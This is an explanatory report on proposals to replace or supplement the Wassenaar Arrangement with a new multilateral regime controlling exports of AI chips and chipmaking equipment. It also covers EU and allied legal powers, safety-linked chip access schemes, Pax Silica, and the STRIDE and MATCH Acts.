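# Proposals for a new multilateral regime to control exports of AI chips

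## Why do critics say the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot control AI chips?

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a voluntary agreement among 42 states to keep common lists of weapons and dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) and to control their export. Its members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. They decide everything by consensus, so any member can keep a new item off the lists. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, think tanks, former officials and legislators have argued that such a body cannot control exports of AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run AI models, or of the machines that make them. Many of these critics want a new grouping without Russia.

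### Export controls and the chip rules of October 2022

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Only national governments issue these licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods, including chips, and the State Department licenses most weapons.

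*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sorts American export controls into four kinds. List-based controls cover specified items. End-user controls restrict sales to particular buyers, mainly through the Entity List, which names firms such as Huawei. End-use controls restrict sales for particular purposes, such as making advanced chips, and services controls cover help that people or companies give even when no controlled good changes hands. The United States can apply most of these controls to a single country. It can also use the foreign direct product rule to control certain goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology.

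Before October 2022, the United States mostly refused advanced chips to known Chinese military customers and let everyone else in China buy them. In 2015, for example, the Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling processors to four Chinese organisations working on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which supported nuclear weapons research. Military customers could easily evade the policy by using shell companies. Allen and Goldston cite a 2022 study which found that American firms had designed most of the advanced chips the Chinese military was buying.

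On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting high-end AI chips for all buyers in China, not only military ones. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. BIS has revised the rules several times since. In October 2023 it extended them to the slightly slower chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, was still selling to China. The latest revision, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out in November. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, and restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from countries of concern.

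BIS wrote these rules on its own authority, outside Wassenaar. The rules left a gap because American firms do not make everything a chip plant needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms make a lot of other equipment. An American official told Reuters at the time that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join.

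### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The United States and six West European states started Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), on 1 January 1950 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet Union. Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, describes CoCom as an informal arrangement, set up in secret and without a treaty. After the Cold War, its 17 members agreed to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Russia, the Soviet Union's successor state, was among Wassenaar's 33 founding members. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, writes in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that Wassenaar also differs from CoCom in having no specific target and no process for members to veto one another's exports.

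To add an item to the Wassenaar dual-use list, a member proposes it and the others consider it against four criteria that Bown sets out. Non-members should not already supply the item, members should be able to control it in practice, the entry needs a "clear and objective specification", and no other regime should already cover the item. An Experts Group works on the lists, and the Plenary, which normally meets once a year in December, must then approve the change by consensus. Each government still has to write the new entry into its own law. In the EU, the European Commission does this for all member states at once by amending Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation.

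AI chips fit these criteria fairly well, at least on paper, and the larger obstacles to controlling them are political. A performance threshold is a clear specification. The first criterion is harder to meet, because one company in Taiwan, which is not a member, makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. But Taiwan copies the Wassenaar list into its own controls, which solves most of that problem.

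### The case against Wassenaar

Most critics begin with Russia's veto. The Commission complained in a strategy paper that Russia had "blocked the adoption of important controls on emerging technologies", and EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes new dual-use listings as effectively stalled since 2022. Outsiders cannot check this directly because members keep their deliberations confidential. They have to rely on statements from governments that wanted the controls, and on the fact that many of those governments later adopted similar controls at home. The later adoption seems fairly persuasive evidence.

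The other members cannot expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and creating one would require Russia's consent. *COCOM's Daughter?* (Wolf and Weinstein 2022), which calls for an additional regime, notes that members cannot expel even a state that has invaded a fellow member. Reinsch doubts that the other members would act together in any case. He thinks several would oppose an expulsion, and that the result would be "Wassenaar minus three or four".

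The Wassenaar Arrangement would have difficulty keeping up with chips even if Russia left. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by Altynay Junusova and Reinsch, says listing a new technology can take up to three years. The number of transistors on a chip has tended to double about every two years, so a threshold could be out of date by the time members agreed on it. Even BIS, which didn't need other countries' agreement, took a year to deal with Nvidia's slower chips.

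Critics also point to the founding text, which says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", whereas the American chip controls are directed at China. The clause has not stopped the United States from applying its own China-specific rules while remaining a member, because it governs what members do jointly. The founding text, in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, also provides for cooperation to keep sensitive dual-use items from military users where a state's behaviour causes "serious concern". The clause against targeting states matters more for its effect on allied law. Wolf and Weinstein argue that allies built their statutes around the mandates of Wassenaar and its sister regimes for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods. As a result, most allies could not restrict unlisted goods for one country or one buyer unless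 weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo were involved.

Even if Russia dropped its objections and AI chips went onto the list, each government would still decide for itself whether to grant a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves that decision as "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so a member could approve every sale to China without breaking any rule. In practice, members' licensing policies do differ. Allen and Goldston reported in March 2025 that American applications to sell controlled chips to China generally faced a presumption of denial, while Japan's 2023 equipment controls reportedly carried no such presumption.

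Governments also decide on exports at different speeds. Sujai Shivakumar and colleagues, in CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, give the example of Project 909, a Chinese chipmaking programme of the 1990s. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing applications from American companies.

Finally, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have significant chip industries but are not members. All three have adopted controls similar to the Wassenaar list, so their absence affects negotiations more than coverage. Taiwan's government, for example, takes no part when members discuss a chip threshold. China is not a member either, so it has no Wassenaar duty to control its own exports. If it joined, however, it would have the same veto as Russia and would presumably use it to block controls aimed at itself.

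In Wassenaar's defence, members undertake to control what is on its list but remain free to control more, as the United States did in 2022 and the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. A good deal of national law also relies on the list, which some non-members copy, and Junusova and Reinsch warn that dissolving Wassenaar could undermine those laws. Even Wolf and Weinstein want to keep the existing regimes and make them as effective as possible, alongside a new one. Critics therefore sometimes state their case too broadly, but they are right that Wassenaar cannot at present get its members to control AI chips together.

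### "Wassenaar minus one"

Some governments have bypassed Russia's veto by adopting the controls it blocked under their own national laws. This approach is now the more common meaning of "Wassenaar minus one", though the term sometimes refers to expelling Russia. During 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Japan and others introduced national controls on items such as quantum computers and semiconductor technology. In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) encouraged such measures by creating a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The exception covered 24 technologies, and 11 countries qualified for at least some of them.

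Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* counts France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among those with national lists. Because the lists differ in wording and coverage and goods move freely inside the single market, an exporter could ship a machine from a country that controls it to one that does not, and sell it outside the EU from there. Article 10 partly addresses this by letting one member state require licences for items on another's list. The Commission publishes a compilation of national lists for that purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

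The Commission went further on 8 September 2025, when for the first time it added controls to the common EU list that had never won consensus in the regimes. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) explains that Article 17(1) of the regulation allows the Commission to amend the list to reflect international commitments that member states have accepted. The Commission treated the blocked controls as such commitments on the grounds that EU states had accepted them as Wassenaar participants, although Wassenaar itself had not adopted them. The new entries covered quantum technologies, chipmaking and testing equipment, integrated circuits and some 3D-printing machines.

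The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, and took effect the next day. Britain introduced broadly matching controls on 16 December. The Commission updated the list again in a regulation published on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

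This is a substantial change because an EU-wide licence requirement no longer has to wait for Russia's agreement. But the Commission can use Article 17(1) only for commitments that member states have already accepted, so it has no general power to design its own chip controls. National governments still decide on each licence. The Commission plans a broader evaluation of the regulation, which Ghebregergis and colleagues think may lead to proposals for faster, autonomous EU controls.

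### What allied laws allow

Allen and Goldston found that the main chip-producing allies' own laws all let them impose list-based controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment without waiting for established regimes such as Wassenaar. The table shows their legal powers in March 2025, before the Commission used Article 17(1).

| Jurisdiction | Power over unlisted items | Use by March 2025 | Main limits |
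|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No power to require chip controls; Article 9 leaves them to member states | None at EU level | Targeting a country or firm takes sanctions, which need unanimity |
| Netherlands | Article 9, through a 2008 decree | Chipmaking equipment from 2023, with later extensions | "Country-neutral" policy; no end-user list |
| Germany | Foreign Trade and Payments Act | 20 dual-use items outside the regimes, including chipmaking equipment added in July 2024 | No end-user list; officials say targeting one country requires sanctions |
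| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023; more announced in January 2025 | End-user list confined to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act, which an August 2024 amendment appears to open to items agreed outside the four regimes | No controls on advanced chip technology beyond the regime lists | End-user list follows UN sanctions |
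| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | 12 categories of wafer-making equipment restricted for China | No services controls |

No ally in the study had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and only Taiwan had anything like a China-wide restriction. None had publicly imposed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. China, by contrast, had adopted close counterparts of the main American tools by the end of 2024.

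Allen and Goldston give the example of Japan, which in 2019 began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan's controls did not apply to the technology once it was abroad. Firms could in principle avoid Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment in the same way.

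Even so, the study concludes that allies had most or all of the legal authority they needed to tighten restrictions, which it distinguishes from the capacity to enforce them and the will to act. The Netherlands and Japan used existing statutes for the controls they announced in March 2023, but these took effect only in September and July respectively. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

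The study's conclusion about authority may be a little generous. The table contains many "no end-user list" entries, and the study recommends that allies pass new laws where necessary to get an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. But the allies' own conduct gives the conclusion some support. Officials told Allen and Goldston that after the invasion of Ukraine they had used existing powers to impose restrictions on Russia that they had previously believed would require new laws.

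## What would a new regime look like?

In May 2022, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein argued that a core group of "techno-democracies", meaning democracies with advanced technology industries, should turn their improvised cooperation on restrictions against Russia into a permanent body. Wolf had run export administration at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Other think tanks have proposed smaller or narrower groups. A separate set of proposals, mostly from people concerned with AI safety, would let countries buy advanced chips if they regulated AI to a common standard.

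### A fifth regime of "techno-democracies"

Wolf and Weinstein want a fifth regime alongside Wassenaar and its three sister regimes. Its members could adopt a control for either of two reasons. One is that the control serves the purpose of an existing regime but Russia or its allies stand in the way there. The other is that it deals with a security or human rights problem outside the existing regimes' mandates. Wolf and Weinstein list four such problems:

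- China's pursuit of economic dominance in key technologies, where this could become a national security threat
- weaknesses in allied supply chains
- the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights
- Chinese and Russian "civil-military fusion", the policy of using commercial technology to strengthen the defence industry

The proposal came five months before the American chip rules of October 2022, but AI chips would easily qualify for control under its criteria. A member could argue that Russia's veto keeps the chips off the Wassenaar list, or that China's armed forces benefit from chips sold to Chinese companies. Many ordinary goods would qualify too, since supply-chain weakness alone could justify controls.

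Wolf and Weinstein expected that an attempt to pursue all these aims at once would fail, so they proposed a gradual start:

1. The allies sign a common document recording the controls they have already agreed to impose on Russia.
2. They adopt a charter like that of the export control working group in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating economic policy.
3. They quickly agree on one new set of controls. The suggested candidate is a licence requirement for unlisted goods going to countries under arms embargoes, including China, when the exporter knows that the end user or end use is military or its government has told it so.

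Each member would need legal power to control unlisted items and to target particular countries, buyers and uses. It would also have to hire more technical experts, coordinate enforcement and align its licensing policy with the others'. Aligning licensing policy is probably the most important condition for AI chips, since the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves licensing decisions to its individual members.

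Most allies would have to pass new laws to meet these conditions. In *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023), taken from testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Wolf says that European and most other allies had to impose their Russia controls under sanctions law because they generally lacked the necessary export control powers. This qualifies the 2022 article's claim that the allies had shown they could change their export control laws. Wolf suggests that the G7 countries first adopt ten standards for export control agencies, covering legal powers, staffing, and the sharing of enforcement information.

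In return, members would lift most export controls on trade among themselves. The United States would also stop applying most of its extraterritorial controls, such as the foreign direct product rule, to exports from member countries. It did the same in 2022 for countries that adopted matching controls on Russia. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker would then mostly have to follow its own government's rules. The United States would lose little from the exemption as long as members' controls matched its own, but it would have less recourse if a member enforced its controls loosely.

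Wolf and Weinstein do not settle which countries should form the core group, and they propose no voting rule. If the new regime worked by consensus, Russia would have no veto, but any single ally could still block a control.

### Smaller groups and narrower mandates

James Lewis, one of the architects of Wassenaar, listed requirements for a new regime in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* in December 2022. He says the members must first share a problem they want to solve. The American president should announce the plan, ideally through the G7, and a white paper should follow immediately with details of membership and scope. Other countries should hold important posts, as they did in the Wassenaar negotiations, where the Dutch chaired the plenary, the Norwegians the group on guidelines and the Germans the group on lists. Lewis prefers a small membership, like that of the Missile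 Technology Control Regime in its early days, when its only members were a few states that made the technology.

Lewis expects a political agreement with common lists and norms to work better than a binding one. He does not think countries will sign a binding agreement or give the United States the veto powers that existed under CoCom. He would also move away from performance thresholds, which allow exports below a set level, and pay more attention to software and research. That advice is hard to apply to AI chips, because governments distinguish them from ordinary processors mainly by using thresholds. Lewis thought the right diplomacy could produce an agreement before January 2025, but no new regime had appeared by then.

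Shivakumar and colleagues, also writing for CSIS, prefer a coalition broader than Wassenaar that would include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan. Members would notify one another of exports in advance and coordinate customs and end-user checks. They say the United States must first decide what it wants to control. BIS named 14 broad areas of technology in 2018 but four years later had still not specified exact requirements for some of them.

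The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, had proposed a more ambitious body before the invasion of Ukraine. Its *Common Code* (2020) recommends a "technology alliance" of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The EU would be a non-voting member. The alliance would have no treaty, and the countries would decide by consensus, with one vote each. It would align members' controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, but it would also set technical standards, invest in digital networks and form a consortium to build chip plants. Its members would include the main equipment-making countries but not Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, so controlling those chips would require a separate arrangement.

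CNAS bases its case for plurilateral controls (matching controls that a small group of countries adopts outside the established regimes) partly on an earlier failure of American controls. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) cites a 2002 study by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China were ineffective. European and Japanese companies had kept selling machines less than two generations behind the best available. CNAS therefore recommends controls only where the target has no workable alternative source. By 2023 CNAS also supported a new regime of techno-democracies. In the meantime, its *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) suggests using Wassenaar's Experts Group to coordinate plurilateral controls, though Russia's membership in Wassenaar would presumably make that awkward.

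Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, favours abandoning general regimes for a separate small group for each technology, made up of the countries able to produce it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can’t ‘Adapt’ to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022). She would also ban exports of certain sensitive technologies to all of China, because exporters often cannot tell whether a Chinese customer has government or military ties. If she is right about this, Wolf and Weinstein's suggested first control would achieve little, since it applies only when the exporter knows or has been warned of a military connection.

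The 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment is close to what Tobin describes. Wolf considers it an important precedent but notes that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese plants make advanced chips, and that neither government agreed to restrict named Chinese companies. Another possible starting point is Chip 4, a working group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China-US Focus reports that some have called it a "rough draft" of a new regime, though it does not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

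Chen and Tozzi make the most detailed recent case for starting with equipment in *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published by Just Security in July 2026. They propose a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The six would first align their controls on the machines that make, test and package chips, then extend them to other parts of the supply chain, such as specialised chemicals. They argue that China can build an advanced chip industry only if a few countries keep selling it the tools. An earlier paper for Brookings made the same point about American, Japanese and Dutch machines.

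Chen and Tozzi also describe how China benefited when allies adopted controls at different times. Dutch controls on some older immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, took effect only in September 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled the machines beforehand and have since used repeated exposures to make more advanced chips than the equipment could otherwise produce. To get allies to align their controls, Chen and Tozzi would combine favourable trade terms with the threat of extraterritorial American controls, using two bills before Congress, the STRIDE Act and the MATCH Act. They note that CoCom was also backed by a 1951 American law under which countries could lose aid if they let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc.

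### Chips in return for safety commitments

Under the designs described so far, China could not obtain controlled chips or equipment by making its AI systems safer. Some AI governance researchers want to use the allies' control over the chip supply as an incentive for countries to regulate AI. Their model is nuclear agreements, under which countries accept inspections and restrictions in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

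*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe systems, particularly with poorer countries. They would also impose export controls on chips, and possibly on large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models (the learned numbers that make a model work), to keep non-members from undercutting the agreement. O'Keefe thinks the regime could at first look much like CoCom.

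A central organisation would publish standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Experts from the organisation and other members would check compliance, and a member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that a country that received chips or model weights as part of benefit-sharing could leave the agreement and keep them. Subsidised access to a model that runs elsewhere would be easier to withdraw.

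*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes access to chips more directly conditional on a country's AI regulation. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether each country's regulation met them. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield bases this on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without approved safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would be effective because companies have to keep buying new chips to compete at the frontier, so a stockpile soon loses its value.

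The Secure Chips Agreement would need active participation from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and it would affect less than 1 percent of high-end chips. Belfield accepts that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions. The plan assumes that the best AI systems will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says it would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

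*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) goes further and proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The proposal combines a chip registry, export controls and production caps with limits built into the hardware. American companies would face the same ceiling as Chinese ones. An expert panel would revise the ceiling regularly, because more efficient methods would make any fixed limit out of date.

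The United States introduced its own tiered system, the "AI diffusion rule", in January 2025. It divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule before it was due to take effect that May. Unlike Belfield's agreement, the rule was a national regulation that other countries had no part in making.

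The table compares the five designs that come closest to a standing institution.

| Design | Purpose | Members | Controlled items | Decision rule | Benefits of joining | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein's fifth regime | Address threats outside existing mandates or blocked by Russia | Techno-democracies, not named | Unlisted goods, software and technology; some buyers and uses | Left open | Easier trade; exemption from most US extraterritorial controls | Non-members remain under those controls |
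| CNAS technology alliance | Keep democracies ahead in technology | Ten countries, plus the EU | Chipmaking equipment first | Consensus; no vote for the EU | Joint investment and supply chains | None proposed |
| CoCom 2.0 | Limit Chinese chipmaking | Six chip and equipment producers | Equipment first, then other parts of the supply chain | Left open | Trade terms; equal rules for companies | US controls on unaligned allies' equipment |
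| Chips for Peace | Prevent AI catastrophes and share benefits | Most states that accept the package | Chips, equipment; possibly cloud computing and model weights | Negotiated standards, applied nationally | Model access, computing capacity or cash | Expulsion and loss of access |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Spread frontier AI regulation | Chip producers first, then compliant states | Large quantities of top AI chips | Agency assesses compliance | Continued chip supply | No large imports until compliant |

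China could not join the first three, because the fifth regime and the CNAS alliance are for democracies and CoCom 2.0 exists to restrict China. O'Keefe leaves open whether Chips for Peace should admit only democracies, but thinks China's absence would seriously weaken it if the Chinese chip industry became independent. Belfield would let China buy chips once it met the safeguards, and argues that this is less hostile than the existing controls. The offer would be credible only if the United States were willing to sell. Belfield also says that the current controls have strong support in both American parties, which makes such willingness hard to imagine at present. A global pause would need China to participate, since a country outside it could continue training.

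### A chip order from Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company orders several thousand advanced American AI chips for a data centre and plans to rent most of the capacity to a Chinese AI developer. The chips would never enter China, because the developer would use them remotely over a network. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) mentions American guidance from May 2026 on chips destined for Chinese-headquartered entities outside China, but here the buyer is Malaysian and only the tenant is Chinese. The latest BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, covers such orders more directly. The question is what an international regime would add to these American rules.

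**Wolf and Weinstein's fifth regime.** The suggested first control would probably not apply, because the chips are going to Malaysia, which is not under an arms embargo. Members would have to agree on a further control covering data centres that serve Chinese companies, and Malaysia would have no say unless it joined. If members agreed, and aligned their licensing policies as the proposal requires, the Malaysian company could not get around an American refusal by ordering similar chips from another member.

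Under CoCom 2.0, the order would depend on national rules alone, because the regime would initially cover only equipment. The regime might even increase demand for this kind of rental, since a Chinese developer that cannot buy good chips at home has more reason to rent them abroad.

**The Secure Chips Agreement.** The agency's assessment of Malaysian AI regulation would decide whether the sale could go ahead. If Malaysia had not met the safeguards, members would refuse a large order even if every tenant were Malaysian. Belfield calls a country that offers computing power without proper oversight a "compute haven". If Malaysia had met the safeguards, the sale could proceed, and the Chinese tenant would not automatically be a problem. Malaysian regulators would require the developer to give notice of large training runs and assess their risks.

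Each design could therefore fail by another's standards. A compliant Malaysia might lawfully supply computing power to a Chinese developer with military customers, which would defeat the purpose of Wolf and Weinstein's regime. But their regime could block a careful Chinese developer while doing nothing about a careless one in a member country. Chips for Peace could be stricter than either, because its members might control cloud computing and set the terms for any outsider's use of it.

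### Would a broad mandate turn into protectionism?

Wolf and Weinstein say their regime must not become a tool of mercantilist or protectionist policy. They admit that the line will be difficult to draw but think a clear mandate would make it possible. Two years earlier, Wolf had warned that controls become less effective when governments use them for "purely economic or trade policy objectives" (Export Compliance Daily, 2020). One of the ten standards in Wolf's testimony would forbid purely protectionist uses. That standard is a weak safeguard, because a government can usually find some security reason for a measure that also helps its own industry.

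The two kinds of aim mix easily in the proposals. Chen and Tozzi want to restrict equipment partly because China is gaining ground in the ordinary chips used in cars and refrigerators. They also mention that Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies would no longer have to compete with Chinese ones for ASML's machines. Dependence on Chinese chips may well be a security risk, but a competitor seeking protection from Chinese chipmakers would ask for the same controls.

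CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how the United States and China used export controls for bargaining in 2025. In a June deal, China agreed to issue licences for rare earths, and the United States lifted new controls and allowed licensed exports of Nvidia's H20 chips. Members of a regime who had tightened their own rules on security grounds would have reason to feel misled by such a deal. This objection seems strong against a regime whose mandate includes economic dominance and supply chains, but it is much weaker against one limited to AI chips above a stated performance level and the machines needed to make them.

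### Do the members share a problem?

A narrow mandate still needs a purpose that all members accept. Lewis warns that preserving American technological dominance is not such a purpose because it conflicts with European concerns, and that some Asian countries also dislike separating their economies from China's. Yet Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Wolf says in other testimony that the allies will have to believe that new controls serve their own security.

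Lewis would base the case for a new regime on China's predatory trade practices, theft of intellectual property and coercion of other countries. More governments might accept that case, but it would bring economic grievances back into the mandate and make the protectionism problem worse. Wolf and Weinstein acknowledge that few issues are as clear as one country's invasion of another. The safety-based designs start from a different common concern, the risk of an AI catastrophe, and O'Keefe points to international declarations on AI safety as early signs of agreement. But China may share that concern, which would make it a poor reason to exclude China permanently.

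Limiting military use of advanced chips is probably the most promising basis for a regime aimed at China. It fits the traditional purpose of export controls and does not require allies to endorse American economic leadership. Even so, CNAS found in 2023 that allies had different China strategies and disagreed about how far those strategies should include economic restrictions.

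## Would allies join, and who would bear the cost?

Nearly every design for a new regime depends on the Netherlands and Japan, and most also need South Korea and Taiwan. The Trump administration has tried to attract such countries with a voluntary coalition, Pax Silica, and with better trade terms. Many in Congress would rather compel them. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would extend American controls to allies' chipmaking equipment if those allies did not tighten their own rules. In early December 2026 Congress was deciding whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch government was openly campaigning against the act.

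### Persuasion through Pax Silica

The State Department held the first Pax Silica summit on 12 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, calls it an "economic security coalition" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Its members want to rely less on a few sources, above all China, for chips, critical minerals and other inputs to AI.

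Ten more countries signed the founding declaration of the Pax Silica coalition at a second summit in June 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries after that summit, plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes complaints that the group is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. The European Commission signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). According to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force.

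Joining has therefore required little of members. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the pact in Washington the same week the Netherlands was lobbying there against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Dutch chip companies were meanwhile joining a delegation to China, according to one source (Xu, 2026, *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs*).

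On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists the partners as Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Britain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, on:

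- innovation policy
- the adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The declaration does not commit anyone to export controls. Its signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies" against illicit transfer, a term it defines broadly to include software, materials, components and know-how. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the agreement as political cooperation, with no trade bans or treaty obligations. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, adds that the signatories have no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China. The declaration does not name China.

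The list of signatories is also a poor fit for an export control regime. Of the six countries in Chen and Tozzi's "CoCom 2.0", only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed on 15 November. Singapore also signed, in the same month that BIS named it a country with a high risk of diversion. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to follow within days. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) summarises EU governments' objections before the signing as vague definitions, a dispute over the term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate.

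Pax Silica gives officials a place to meet, which any regime would need, and the working group on technology security could in principle draft a common control list later. So far, though, Pax Silica's rapid growth mostly shows that many governments will sign a declaration that does not restrict their trade with China.

### Trade terms in return for controls

The STRIDE Act would add structure to US efforts to persuade allies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in late April 2026, along with 21 other export control bills. Chen and Tozzi write in Just Security that the act would require the secretary of state to agree a "shared set of objectives" with allies and align controls across the chip supply chain, including chip design software, skilled workers and chemicals such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits.

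Chen and Tozzi call the STRIDE Act the "carrots" and the MATCH Act the "sticks". "Carrots" is generous, because the STRIDE Act mainly requires American diplomats to coordinate, and the rewards would have to come from trade agreements. Their example is the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the United States and Taiwan, which offers Taiwan preferable terms and access to the American market. Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to amend its export control regulations to incorporate the foreign direct product rule, which would give it a power that no ally had in March 2025.

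This commitment is more specific than anything in Pax Silica. It would be hard to repeat with the Netherlands. Each EU member state decides on its own export licences, but the European Commission negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, so Washington cannot offer the Dutch a separate tariff deal. Countries that the United States has recently hit with tariffs may also see better terms as less of a reward. An ally that tightens its controls to get a tariff lowered could reasonably say that it acted under pressure.

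### How the MATCH Act would work

Legislators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in both chambers on 2 April 2026. Its sponsors include the Republicans John Moolenaar and Pete Ricketts and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), which supports the bill, sets out how it would operate:

1. The bill would ban the sale and servicing of critical chipmaking tools to advanced plants in China. The tools include immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching systems, which carve circuits at very low temperatures. Five Chinese chip companies would lose imports, servicing and technical support: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. Plants in China under American or allied control could continue to buy.
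2. Allies would have 150 days after enactment to show sufficient progress in aligning their own controls.
3. If an ally did not, the secretary of commerce would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to its equipment.
4. The administration could use a national security waiver to allow more time for negotiation.

Chen and Tozzi give the deadline as 240 days, possibly because they were describing the version of the bill that the House committee advanced. CNAS gave 150 days in April, as did news reports in October, November and December, so 150 is more likely to be right for the bill now under negotiation.

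Supporters of the MATCH Act have a precedent in the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, or Battle Act, which backed CoCom by threatening to cut off "all military, economic, or financial assistance". The comparison gives them limited support because Western Europe depended on American aid in 1951, and Congress was threatening to withdraw that aid. The MATCH Act would instead regulate what a Dutch company sells from the Netherlands, which is why the Dutch argue about sovereignty as well as money.

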